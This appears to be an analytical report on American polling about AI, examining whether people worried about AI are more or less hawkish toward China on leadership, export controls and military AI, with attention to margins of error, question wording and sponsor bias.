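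Margins of error are wider for subgroups than for a whole poll. AP-NORC (2026) reports a margin of 3.8 points for the 1,117 adults in its May poll, but 8.7 for the 219 who were independents or gave no party. The margin on a difference between two groups is wider than either group's own. For the 412 Republicans and 486 Democrats, the margins are a little under 6 points each, and the margin on the difference works out to about 8. In AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's tables for a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, one column is based on 55 Hispanic respondents. Scaled up from the poll's overall margin of 4.2 points, the margin for that column is about 18 points.

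A pollster would need about 5,000 respondents instead of 1,000 to cut the margin of error for the very worried from 11 points to 5. Splitting the sample more evenly would be cheaper. If AP-NORC compared the 64% of its September sample who said "too fast" with everyone else, the margin would be roughly 6 points, after allowing for the weighting that its published margin implies. But the "too fast" group includes people with mild complaints about chatbots, who would dilute the effect if only strong fear changes how someone thinks about China.

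A poll of this size that finds no gap is weak evidence that none exists. With a margin of 9 points, a measured difference of zero is compatible with worried people being eight points more hawkish than others, or eight points less. It is also just as easy to mistake a chance result for a real gap. Four kinds of worry and five kinds of hawkishness give twenty pairs of questions, and even if no pair were really connected, about one in twenty would pass the usual significance test by chance. One striking result out of twenty is weak evidence until another poll finds it too.

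### Controlled and uncontrolled links

Comparing people within a party is the simplest way to hold a factor fixed. A regression, a statistical model that predicts one answer from several others, holds many factors fixed at once, which also changes what the result means.

Suppose a survey measures how strongly people support developing AI faster than China, how much they worry about AI, and how much benefit they expect from it. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear link. Call the correlation between worry and support $r_{1y}$, the one between expected benefits and support $r_{2y}$, and the one between worry and expected benefits $r_{12}$. The link between worry and support, with expected benefits held fixed, is then

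$$\beta_1 = \frac{r_{1y} - r_{2y}\,r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}.$$

In an invented but plausible example, worry has a correlation of −0.05 with support for the race, so worried people are very slightly less supportive. Expected benefits have a correlation of 0.60 with support and −0.30 with worry, since people who fear AI tend to expect less good from it. Controlling for expected benefits, the standardized coefficient on worry is (−0.05 + 0.18) / 0.91, or about +0.14, so the link between worry and support changes from slightly negative to positive.

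The −0.05 is the sum of two links with opposite signs. Worried people expect fewer benefits from AI, and people who expect fewer benefits care less about the race, which contributes about −0.19. The remaining +0.14 means that among people who expect the same benefits, those who are more worried tend to be keener on beating China, perhaps because they think something so dangerous should not be in Chinese hands. But worried people in general are not keener, because so many of them think AI isn't worth racing for.

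Which number to report depends on the question. The uncontrolled figure, −0.05, is the right one for asking whether people who fear AI form a dovish constituency. A senator looking for voters to back a slowdown needs that figure because she can't hold worried people's low expectations of AI fixed. In this example she would be disappointed, since a correlation of −0.05 means that worry accounts for a quarter of one percent of the variation in support. A campaigner would be wrong to use the controlled figure, +0.14, to claim that frightened voters are hawks.

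Someone who asks whether worry itself changes people's views needs something closer to the controlled figure, but the right estimate depends on what causes what. If people worry about AI because they see little good in it, the model is right to hold those low expectations fixed. If worry instead makes people stop believing in the benefits, holding that belief fixed removes part of worry's effect, and −0.05 is the better estimate. These two cases can't be distinguished with a single survey, because it measures all three attitudes at once. Party is a safer control because most adults had a party before they had an opinion about AI.

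Causation could also run from views of China to worry about AI. Someone who already regards Beijing as an enemy may worry about AI because they expect Beijing to use it. Interpreting the regression result as an effect of worry would then be a mistake, and controlling for benefits would not reveal it.

Controls also depend on how well the survey questions measure them. If 30% of the variation in the answers about benefits were noise, from people who misread the question or answered at random, the controlled link in the example would drop from +0.14 to +0.08, because the control would remove only part of the confounding. A control can also be too similar to the outcome. Controlling for whether people see China as a threat, when testing whether worried people want to beat China, means comparing people who already agree about most of what hawks and doves dispute.

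An experiment would better isolate the effect of worry. A pollster could have a random half of respondents read about AI systems acting outside human control, then ask everyone about China. Random assignment would make the two halves similar in party, age and the benefits they expect from AI, so any large difference in their answers would come from the reading. But the effect might fade within days, and a short text can only slightly increase worry among people who have followed the news all year.

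### Running the test on individual answers

The data from AP-NORC's September poll would settle the matter directly, because they would show how each respondent answered both questions. Labow's page lists public use files, but it had no link to them on 8 October, when the results came out. AP-NORC offers such files for older polls, including one on suburban politics, so it may well add this one.

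With the data file, the analysis takes an afternoon. The analyst marks whether each respondent said "too fast" and whether they called competition extremely or very important, dropping people who skipped either question. She applies the weights and compares the percentage calling competition important among those who said "too fast" with the percentage among those who did not. The difference is the link before any controls, and she should compute its margin of error with software that allows for the weighting. She then makes the same comparison separately for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Next she fits a regression with party, age, sex and education, and adds attitudes such as expected benefits in a second step, so that readers can see which addition changes the figure. She should also repeat the analysis with the full range of answers instead of a yes-or-no cut-off, since the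 limits above show how much a cut-off can affect the result.

She should also repeat it with the question about keeping AI under human control, which is closer to worry about loss of control. Only about a fifth of the sample gave that a low priority, so the comparison would have a margin of error of about 7 points.

Pew's data would take more effort to analyze, because Pew asked about pace in February and about leadership in June. Everyone in the June survey belongs to Pew's American Trends Panel, a group that takes its surveys repeatedly. If the February respondents came from the same panel, Pew could match the answers of anyone who took both surveys. Some people would have changed their minds between surveys, which would make any link look weaker than it is.

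CBS and Politico each asked about both AI's dangers and competition with other countries in a single poll, so either could publish the comparison from answers it already has. AIPI could do the same with any poll that covers both subjects. Adding two columns to its 82 pages of June tables, one for people who are very worried about AI and one for everyone else, would show the uncontrolled link directly.

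## Whether worried people would give up the lead over China

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, though fewer than half feel strongly about it. When pollsters make them choose between leading and safety, more choose safety, but the margin is smaller when the question mentions China. No pollster seems to have published those results separately for people who worry about AI. But some polls find majorities for safety so large that most worried people must have chosen it.

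### How much leading matters to Americans

In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, and 22% called it not too important or not at all important. Democrats were twice as likely as Republicans to say it had little or no importance (29% to 14%), and women were somewhat more likely than men to say so (25% to 18%). Only 11% of adults aged 65 and over agreed. Adults under 30 were the only group in which more people said it had little or no importance (36%) than called it extremely or very important (26%).

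Pew also asked which country is ahead. Only 12% said the United States, while 36% said China, 18% said the two were level and 33% weren't sure. Chatbot users were more likely than others to name the United States (16% against 9%), but 36% of both groups named China. Pew didn't report answers on the importance of leading by chatbot use, so its figures don't show whether users care more about the race. Pew Research Center (2026) asked for the comparison with China directly before the question on leadership, so respondents had just been thinking about China when they answered it.

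In an earlier survey, from spring 2025, the policy research institute RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% chose 6 or more and 37% chose 10. Concern about China becoming the world leader drew almost identical scores, with 72% at 6 or more and 38% at 10. Because a 6 is only one step above the middle of the scale, the 72% who rated American leadership at 6 or more should be compared with the 77% in Pew's survey who called it at least somewhat important. RAND describes the result as a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win. That description fits the 37% who chose 10, which RAND had labelled "critical to U.S. national interest", better than it fits the people who chose 6.

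After controlling for sex, education and age, RAND found that people more familiar with AI applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars thought American leadership more important. But they were about as concerned about Chinese leadership as people who knew little about AI. RAND concludes that many people want the United States to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, and dislike a Chinese lead because they generally see China as a competitor.

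If RAND is right, attitudes to the AI race come from both wanting one's own country to lead and fearing a Chinese lead. Worry about AI probably affects only the first, since someone who expects little good from AI has less reason to want her country to lead in it but as much reason as anyone to fear China leading. Worried people would then look dovish on Pew's question and no different from others on RAND's question about China, so a poll would need to ask both.

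RAND's report can't confirm this because it doesn't measure fear of AI. Its claim that concern about China reflects broader views "rather than fears about AI specifically" goes further than its model supports. Familiarity with AI is a poor proxy for fear, since people who use AI every day can be excited by it or frightened of it. The model also leaves out party affiliation. If Republicans and Democrats differ in how familiar they are with AI, party may explain some of the link between familiarity and wanting the US to lead.

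Age could make worried people look hawkish on Pew's question even if worry has no effect. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 56% were more concerned than excited about AI, and the share rose from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. Older people are also the most likely to call American leadership important. If concern made no difference among people of the same age, the two surveys' age figures imply that about 46% of concerned people would call American leadership extremely or very important, against about 40% of everyone else. Party has the opposite effect, but only by about two points on this measure of worry, because Democrats were only somewhat more likely than Republicans to be concerned (61% against 52%).

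### Choosing between safety and the lead

In April, the American polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about this trade-off. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. He gives no percentages, so the majority could be narrow or overwhelming. Among Republicans, he says only that more favoured regulation than opposed it.

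The firm had asked a similar question in March 2025, about rules that would make American companies less competitive globally, and found that majorities of each party's supporters favored stricter rules. The Republican majority may have become a plurality because the newer question named China, or because Republicans had changed their minds. The 2025 poll also found majorities in both parties for maintaining America's lead and slowing China's AI development. Swartz concludes that voters care about both safety and the lead, and that most pick safety when they have to choose.

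Larger majorities favour safety when the trade-off is a general slowdown. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9% were opposed. When asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down for the same purpose. Another 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. It also reports that 81% put safety ahead of leading the innovation race, while 69% thought it important to keep competing with China.

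In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, voters chose safety review over helping companies develop AI quickly, by 69% to 19%. Before choosing, they were told that some leaders wanted to help American companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors", while some officials feared that advanced models could threaten national security.

In a June 2024 poll reported by TIME, the same institute asked people to choose between safety and beating China. Half thought the United States should use its advantage in AI to prevent any country from building a powerful system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23% thought it should build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over Beijing. The remaining 27% chose neither or weren't sure. But the popular option did not involve giving up the lead, since the United States could hardly impose limits on every country without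 one, so a hawk who feared a Chinese superweapon could also have chosen it.

America's New Majority Project, the Republican-leaning group, got a different answer by asking which danger was greater. In its poll, 43% agreed that the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home. Agreement was 47% among Republicans, 37% among Democrats and only 23% among Generation Z. The poll is probably a few years old, since the group wrote that the White House's 2022 "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" might inspire future legislation.

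In March 2026, the pollster Scott Rasmussen surveyed 1,000 registered voters for Napolitan News Service (2026), asking whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Light regulation seemed the bigger risk to 43% and strict rules to 33%, while 23% were unsure. Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to call light regulation riskier, by 48% to 42%, so the fear of losing to China didn't divide voters along the usual party lines.

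Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports on a survey for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations. More Americans supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for the country to lead China in technology. The same person could hold both views, so unlike the trade-offs above, this result doesn't establish that anyone would give up the lead to get those protections.

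### What the wording and the sponsors do

The table arranges the results by how plainly the choice set out a cost in the race with China.

| Poll | What choosing safety could cost | Chose safety | Chose speed or the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Less help for American companies to develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% |
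| America's New Majority Project, before it raised China | Slower AI development | 66% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, after it raised China | Slower AI development, with a Chinese lead in mind | 50% | 33% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024, in TIME | A decisive advantage over Beijing | 50% | 23% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | China might become the world leader | 43% | 33% |

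Respondents favor safety by at least 47 points when the question doesn't mention China, and by 10 to 27 points when it does. The polls also differ in many other ways, including their dates and samples, so the pattern alone proves little. The before-and-after question from the America's New Majority Project is better evidence, because the same people answered both times, and the margin for limits fell from 47 points to 17. Some people may have changed their answer because they recognized the pollster's purpose. The split over falling behind in Politico's September poll also fits the pattern.

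The two questions about the bigger risk got different results largely because they treated different things as certain. The America's New Majority Project asked people to compare a Chinese lead that had already come about with "rapid AI development", a phrase that doesn't mention any harm. Rasmussen presented the Chinese lead as a possible side effect and compared it with companies acting with little oversight, an unattractive prospect when 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, as Quinnipiac found. Neither question is balanced. A fairer one would ask which of two equally certain outcomes is worse, such as an AI system escaping human control or China becoming the leading AI power.

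Poll answers also depend on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 57% chose a ban on local data centres when the other option was data centres with no AI-specific rules. Support for the same ban fell to 38% when the other option included safeguards. Voters who choose "safety" over "the lead" may likewise be rejecting an unregulated race, and they might pick a regulated race over both if a pollster offered it.

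Sponsors tend to write questions that help their cause. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution. In its June 2026 question, the safety option listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, while the other option mentioned only helping companies and avoiding new review requirements. The America's New Majority Project advises readers that the threat of a Chinese lead can soften support for restrictions, which suggests it was testing a campaign message. The Human Artistry Campaign represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens.

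Two survey results deserve more weight because their sponsors had no obvious reason to want them. The America's New Majority Project still found 50% for limits and 33% for speed after reminding respondents about China. In a 2025 survey sponsored by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think-tank that promotes American competitiveness in AI, Gallup found that Americans favoured both US advancement in AI and safety rules. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that campaigns for regulation, reports that 80% of respondents to that survey, including 79% of Republicans, wanted to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

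### Dovish or only domestic

People who choose safety over the lead are mostly expressing a view about domestic policy. The rules in these questions bind American companies, and people can support them without trusting China or wanting a deal with it. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 66% at first wanted limits on rapid development, and 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. At least 40% of the sample must have held both views, or at least three-fifths of those who wanted limits. A candidate who assumed that people who want limits also support a treaty with Beijing would be wrong about many of them.

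Other polls show a similar pattern. In a May Fox News poll, voters said AI needs regulation but split almost evenly on whether to coordinate with other countries. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that two-thirds of respondents in a June poll put keeping powerful AI from adversaries above faster innovation. People prefer denying China technology over speed by about as much as they prefer safety over speed, so those who reject speed can't all be doves. Support for safety isn't limited to doves either. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, polled 750 Republican voters in May. Its *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) found that 81% thought the government should have the authority to delay a new AI system if security experts found a serious cyber or biological threat.

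Someone who knowingly accepts a Chinese lead for the sake of safety is less hawkish, at least on whether the United States should lead, and Change Research's majority is the best evidence that such people are common. But some of that majority may not have believed the trade-off was real. The question described rules that could cede the country's lead, and Pew found two months later that only 12% of adults thought the country had one. A voter who thinks China is already ahead gives up no lead by choosing stricter rules, and one who thinks safer products sell better may expect the rules to help American companies. A pollster could check by asking respondents afterwards whether they thought strict rules would make the country fall behind.

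### How worried people would choose

In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. El Balad reports that 81% put safety ahead of staying in front. If that figure is right, at least 54% of the sample held both views, so at least 74% of the people concerned about survival would put safety ahead of the lead. By the same arithmetic, at least half of the 38% who were very concerned would do so.

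At least 57% of the people concerned that AI could end humanity must also think it important to keep competing with China, since 73% of adults have that concern and 69% think competing is important. At least 23% of all adults must hold both views and also be willing to put safety before winning, because the shares who don't hold each view are 27%, 31% and 19%, which add up to 77%.

These minimums don't settle whether worried people are more willing than others to risk the lead, because between 30% and 100% of the remaining 27% could have put safety first. The question about safety and the innovation race also didn't mention China, and some worried people might answer differently if it mentioned a Chinese lead.

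Differences between groups suggest that worried people are more willing to give up the lead. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, the groups that were more concerned about AI mostly chose safety review more often. It was chosen by 78% of voters aged 65 and over, compared with 55% of those under 35, and by 74% of Democrats, compared with 62% of Republicans. Women also chose it somewhat more often than men. But Pew's survey found that older Americans also care most about leading, so they seem both to put safety first and to want to lead.

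The only evidence on individuals is about regulation at home. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of people who expected AI's impact to be "very negative" thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 65% of all adults. Party can't explain the whole difference, because the figure was only 77% even among Democrats. The centre doesn't give the size of the pessimistic group, so chance may explain part of the remaining six points. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, also found that people who see AI as a high risk support regulation more.

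Pew may already have the data to compare how worried and unworried people view the lead. In August, Pew Research Center (2026) published answers to its standard question on whether AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. That survey also had 3,488 respondents and was apparently the same one that asked about the lead. If so, Pew could report how important leading is to concerned people and to everyone else, with a margin of error of about 4 points on the difference.

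## Worry about AI and support for export controls on China

Export controls are government limits on selling chips, models or computing services to a foreign country. Pollsters sometimes ask people to choose between AI safety and beating China. Someone worried about AI can support export controls without making that choice, because the controls slow AI development in China while helping to keep the United States ahead. This makes support for them harder to classify as hawkish or dovish than other poll answers.

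Companies train the most capable models on large numbers of advanced chips, and American firms such as Nvidia design the best ones. A person who wants AI to develop more slowly may want to withhold these chips from China because less computing power means slower progress. Someone who fears misuse may want to keep powerful models away from the Chinese army or terrorists. Others, including some heads of AI companies, want more time for safety testing. A person with no fear of AI may support the controls only to beat China.

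Fear of AI can also lead people to oppose export controls. If controls persuade Beijing that it is in a race and must make its own chips, they may speed up the race that worried people want to stop. They may also make an agreement harder to reach. In a poll, someone who opposes controls for these reasons would give the same answer as an investor who thinks AI is harmless and wants Nvidia to sell more.

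### Questions that would separate the motives

A pollster could tell most of these supporters apart by asking them two more questions.

| Reason for supporting controls | Should American companies have to slow down too? | Should Washington lift the controls if China accepted inspected limits on its AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the technology | Yes | Yes |
| Buy time for safety work | Yes, once the lead is secure | Probably |
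| Keep dangerous models from hostile users | Not necessarily | No |
| Beat China | No | No |

Suppose that 70% of people who worry about AI and 60% of the rest support export controls. That gap alone would not show that worry makes people hawkish, because worried supporters may have different reasons for wanting controls. If most of them would also slow American companies, and would give up the controls in return for Chinese limits on AI, then they want restraint and see the controls as a way to get some of it. They are hawks who also worry about AI if they answer these questions the same way as unworried supporters.

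People who mainly fear what the Chinese government would do with AI are harder to classify, but on this policy they can reasonably be called hawks because they would keep the controls under almost any agreement.

None of the polls below asked both questions.

### Withholding chips

American Compass, a think-tank that calls for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, commissioned YouGov to interview 1,000 people from 1 to 5 May 2026, matched to a sample of registered voters. Respondents first read that the United States was far ahead in chips, along with one argument for selling them to China and one against. After they chose, YouGov offered a compromise of selling chips a year or two behind the best. In the end, 58% chose "We should prohibit the sale of any AI chips to China", 33% would sell only the less advanced ones and 9% would sell the best, according to American Compass'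 *AI and China Survey* (2026). Support for a complete ban was 67% among Republicans, 55% among independents and 50% among Democrats.

Both arguments were about commercial and strategic advantage, and neither mentioned that AI might be dangerous, so the 58% doesn't measure how many people had safety in mind.

The poll shows that many people who would withhold chips are not hostile to China in general. Overall, 41% wanted to encourage Chinese companies to invest in the United States. Since 91% would withhold at least the most advanced chips, at least 32% of the sample must hold both views. Among Generation Z the minimum is 56%, though only 122 of them took part. American Compass classes 39% of respondents as strong hawks because they call China a rival or adversary, oppose Chinese investment and oppose chip sales. Even in that group, 55% wanted Trump to seek more economic cooperation with Xi,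 and 24% wanted him to take a hard line. Using this scale to test whether people who worry about AI are more hawkish would be partly circular, because someone who backs a chip ban purely out of fear of AI moves a step up the scale.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safeguards, got a higher figure with a simpler question. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), conducted by Morning Consult from 13 to 15 February 2025, asked 2,076 registered voters whether the United States "should restrict chip sales to China to prevent them from developing advanced AI". Of these, 40% strongly agreed, 33% somewhat agreed, 10% disagreed and 18% had no opinion. Respondents were shown no argument against the idea, and the report gives no party split.

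People who want less advanced AI in the world and people who want only America to have it could both agree with that question. The questions before it probably raised support too. Respondents had just said whether China's progress in AI threatened the US, how likely foreign adversaries were to use AI against the US, and how concerned they were about Chinese AI as a security threat (74% were very or somewhat concerned). The questions that measured concern were all about foreign threats or global competition, though respondents could later pick job losses or deepfakes from a list of AI issues for the Trump administration to address. Comparing worried and unworried respondents would therefore mostly show whether people who fear China want to restrict it.

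More recently, some voters may have supported withholding chips from China because they distrust Nvidia, rather than because of their views on AI or foreign policy. Common Dreams' *New Poll* (2026), a release of 23 November, reports that voters want to pause Nvidia's chip sales to China and broadly support investigations of the company, its chief executive Jensen Huang, and Trump. A week earlier, 54% of Americans had said that an affair of Huang's had compromised national security, according to YouGov (2026).

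### Withholding models and cloud services

The AI Policy Institute has repeatedly polled people about exporting AI models rather than chips. In a May poll, apparently from 2024, it named China as a potential US adversary and then asked 1,053 people whether Congress should "make it illegal for powerful AI models to be exported to potential US adversaries". AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* reports 64% in favour and 13% against. In the June 2024 poll that TIME reported, 63% were in favour. The institute repeated the May question word for word with 1,228 people in January 2025, and 63% were in favour, according to AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines*.

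Before answering, respondents in the May and January polls read that Chinese access to these models was "dangerous", that China relied on American technology to improve its own, and that terrorists could use the models for cyber and biological attacks. These arguments combine rivalry with misuse, so a respondent who cared about only one of them had reason to support controls. The opposing arguments were that controls would harm innovation, burden small companies and be difficult to enforce. None of the institute's polls described here gave respondents the argument that controls could feed an arms race, which is one reason a person worried about AI might oppose them.

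The May 2024 poll also covered cloud computing, through which a Chinese firm that can't import advanced chips may be able to rent time on them over the internet from a company like Google or Amazon. The institute asked, "Should we restrict Chinese companies' access to cloud compute?", and 61% said yes, 10% said no and 30% didn't know. Opponents' arguments here did include damage to relations with China, but only to business relations. Democrats supported this restriction much less than the model ban, while Republicans supported the two equally.

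In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about export controls on AI software and hardware to "China, Russia, and other adversary nations", with arguments about national security on one side and competitiveness on the other. Support was 64% (*AI Toplines*, 2026). The following week it asked another 1,023 likely voters about three bills, without giving arguments against any of them. Support was 60% for the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters check for and report signs that chips were going to banned buyers; 63% for the MATCH Act, which would hold companies in allied countries to American rules on selling chipmaking equipment; and 66% for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would strengthen congressional oversight of chip exports (*Export Control Toplines*, 2026).

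| Poll | Sample | Policy | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, May 2024 | 1,053 | Ban model exports | 64% | 60% | 76% |
| AI Policy Institute, May 2024 | 1,053 | Restrict cloud access | 61% | 49% | 76% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024, in TIME | 1,040 | Ban model exports | 63% | 59% | 73% |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | 1,228 | Ban model exports | 63% | 62% | 66% |
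| ARI, February 2025 | 2,076 | Restrict chip sales | 73% | Not published | Not published |
| American Compass, May 2026 | 1,000 | Ban all AI chip sales | 58% | 50% | 67% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | Control exports of AI software and hardware | 64% | 61% | 72% |

### The reasons supporters choose

Only American Compass asked people why they wanted restrictions. It asked the 909 respondents who would ban some or all chip sales which of three arguments was the most compelling. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, and "especially dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian regime". Another 18% chose the argument that China steals American companies' technology and then pushes them out, 17% chose the need to build the biggest possible lead in the race, and 21% thought none of the arguments was good. Supporters of a partial ban were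 more evenly spread, and 26% of them chose the danger argument and 18% the race argument.

Overall, a little over a third of those who want restrictions chose danger, about twice as many as chose the race. Another result in the poll also suggests that winning isn't everyone's motive. American Compass gives the share of Americans who call winning the AI race at least somewhat important as 50% in one place and 54% in another. Even if 54% is correct, at least 37% of respondents would withhold the best chips without considering winning even somewhat important.

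But the popular argument doesn't isolate fear of AI, because it is also about the Chinese Communist Party. People could choose it whether they think AI is dangerous in anyone's hands or only in Beijing's. It also ended with a call to do everything possible to deny China the technology, which nearly restates the complete ban its supporters had just chosen. American Compass could have learned more by showing half the respondents a version limited to the claims that AI is dangerous and that fewer chips would slow it down.

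### Do the people who want AI slowed also want exports banned?

The AI Policy Institute's polls find majorities for both slowing AI and banning exports. In May 2024, 83% of respondents wanted slower progress and 17% wanted faster progress, with no option for the current pace. When the same people could disagree or say they weren't sure, only 50% agreed that it would be good to stop AI progress or slow it significantly. Of the same respondents, 64% wanted to ban model exports. This doesn't show that fear of AI makes people want to deny it to China, because groups of 83% and 64% must overlap even if the two attitudes are unrelated.

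The party figures in that poll seemed to strengthen the inference. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to agree that they felt afraid of AI (71% against 46%), and they were also more supportive of the export ban. The institute has since asked in almost identical words whether people are more excited or more concerned about AI, so its later polls show what happened when the parties' levels of worry changed.

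| Poll | Concerned about AI: Democrats | Concerned about AI: Republicans | Support export restrictions: Democrats | Support export restrictions: Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, May 2024 | 53% | 73% | 60% | 76% |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | 48% | 53% | 62% | 66% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 61% | 52% | 61% | 72% |

By June 2026 Democrats had become more worried about AI than Republicans, but Republican support for controls was still 11 points higher. Democratic concern rose by 13 points while Democratic support for controls barely moved. If worry were the main source of support, Democratic support should have risen too. Opinion of China is a likelier source of the party gap. In American Compass' poll, Republicans were far more likely than Democrats to call the country a rival or an adversary.

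This isn't conclusive either. The 2026 question covered hardware as well as models. If each party made up a third of the May 2024 sample, the margin of error for each party's figures is more than 8 points. Worried people could also be more supportive than others within each party without the difference showing up in the party averages.

Concern about AI rises steeply with age, and so does support for the Chip Security Act, from 43% of voters under 35 to 76% of those 65 and over, according to AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Crosstabs* (2026). Women are more concerned than men (65% against 47%) but less likely to support the act (53% against 69%). Age differences alone would make concerned voters roughly five points more likely than others to support the act, while sex differences alone would make them about three points less likely.

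Men and women were equally likely to oppose the act (15% each), but women were twice as likely to say they weren't sure, which accounts for the gap in support. When the same poll asked whether keeping powerful AI from America's enemies or faster innovation should come first, women were slightly more likely than men to choose keeping it from enemies (70% against 64%). That fits the idea that worry goes with support for keeping AI from enemies, at least when a question doesn't depend on knowing about a bill, but it fits equally well with women caring less about innovation.

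### The missing cross-tabulation

No pollster seems to have published support for export controls separately for people who worry about AI and people who don't. The AI Policy Institute breaks down the answers in its tables by sex, party, race, education, age and 2024 vote. American Compass reports its chip question by party and generation.

The institute could fill the gap by using its poll of 10 and 11 June 2026 to compare support for export controls between voters who are more concerned than excited about AI and everyone else. The concerned group was 56% of voters, and 64% of all voters favoured export controls, so anywhere from 36% to 100% of the concerned group could favour them. The comparison would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so it could detect a large difference but not a modest one. The institute's question about losing control of AI would be less useful, because it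 combined a claim that the risk is serious with a demand that Congress address it, and because the 7% who disagreed are too few to compare with the 84% who agreed.

American Compass may have the better data. It asked respondents how much Chinese progress in AI concerned them in six areas, including superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities), hacking and manufacturing, but it published the answers only by generation. It could check whether people who worry about superintelligence are more likely to want a chip ban than people who are as worried about manufacturing. This wouldn't measure fear of AI in general, because all six questions are about China, but it would help show whether people support a ban partly because they think the technology is dangerous, and not only because they fear losing to a rival.

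## Worry about AI and support for military AI

Published research has compared individuals' worry about AI with their views on military AI, but not with their views on export controls. Jungherr and colleagues predicted that people who see AI as risky would be less willing to let armies use it. They found that these people were slightly more willing, after adjusting for how much good people expect from AI. This is weaker evidence about attitudes toward China than it looks, because in the same data people who distrusted China were no more supportive of military AI than people who trusted it.

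### What the nine-country study asked

The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adults online in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Jungherr and his co-authors had registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they could not quietly change a prediction to fit the data.

Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses are part of killing people, and the others do not kill anyone directly. Within each group, the uses range from supporting human decisions to acting without a human.

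| Use of AI | United States | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.40 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes during combat | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.33 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.36 |
| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.38 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.83 | 5.40 | 5.28 |
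| Detecting and destroying enemy units with no human involved | 4.31 | 4.98 | 5.06 |

The autonomous weapon was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. Americans gave it 4.31, although they also agreed strongly (6.05 out of 7) that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Some apparently make an exception for such a weapon, which the question described as a defence system. Jungherr and colleagues think an offensive weapon would have met more opposition on principle.

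To measure worry, the survey asked how much people agreed with four statements: that AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment, that people risk losing control over their lives as AI takes over decisions, that it will help parties manipulate voters, and that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity. Americans and Chinese respondents both agreed most with the last statement, averaging 5.59 and 4.89 respectively, but Chinese respondents agreed less than Americans with all four. Someone can hold all these beliefs about what AI will do and still hardly worry about it from day to day. Most people Rethink Priorities polled in 2023 reported little day-to-day worry about AI.

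A second set of four statements measured expected benefits, such as economic growth and better handling of crises. The survey also covered hawkishness about military force, opposition on principle to machines that kill, confidence in the international order, and trust in the United States, China and Russia to behave responsibly.

### Worried people were slightly more supportive

The main model predicts each person's average rating of the six uses from all these attitudes together, along with age, sex and education. It gives each country its own baseline, so differences between national averages do not affect the results. Comparing those averages would misleadingly suggest that worry reduces support, because respondents in China were the least worried of the nine countries and the most favourable to military AI.

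The table shows how much support differs, in points on the seven-point scale, when the score on one attitude is higher and the others stay the same. The second and third columns use standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread, so that the attitudes can be compared.

| Attitude | All six uses, one point higher | All six uses, one standard deviation higher | Autonomous weapon only, one standard deviation higher |
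|---|---|---|---|
| Expects benefits from AI | +0.45 | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| Hawkish about military force | +0.17 | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| Sees risks from AI | +0.10 | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Confident in the international order | +0.10 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
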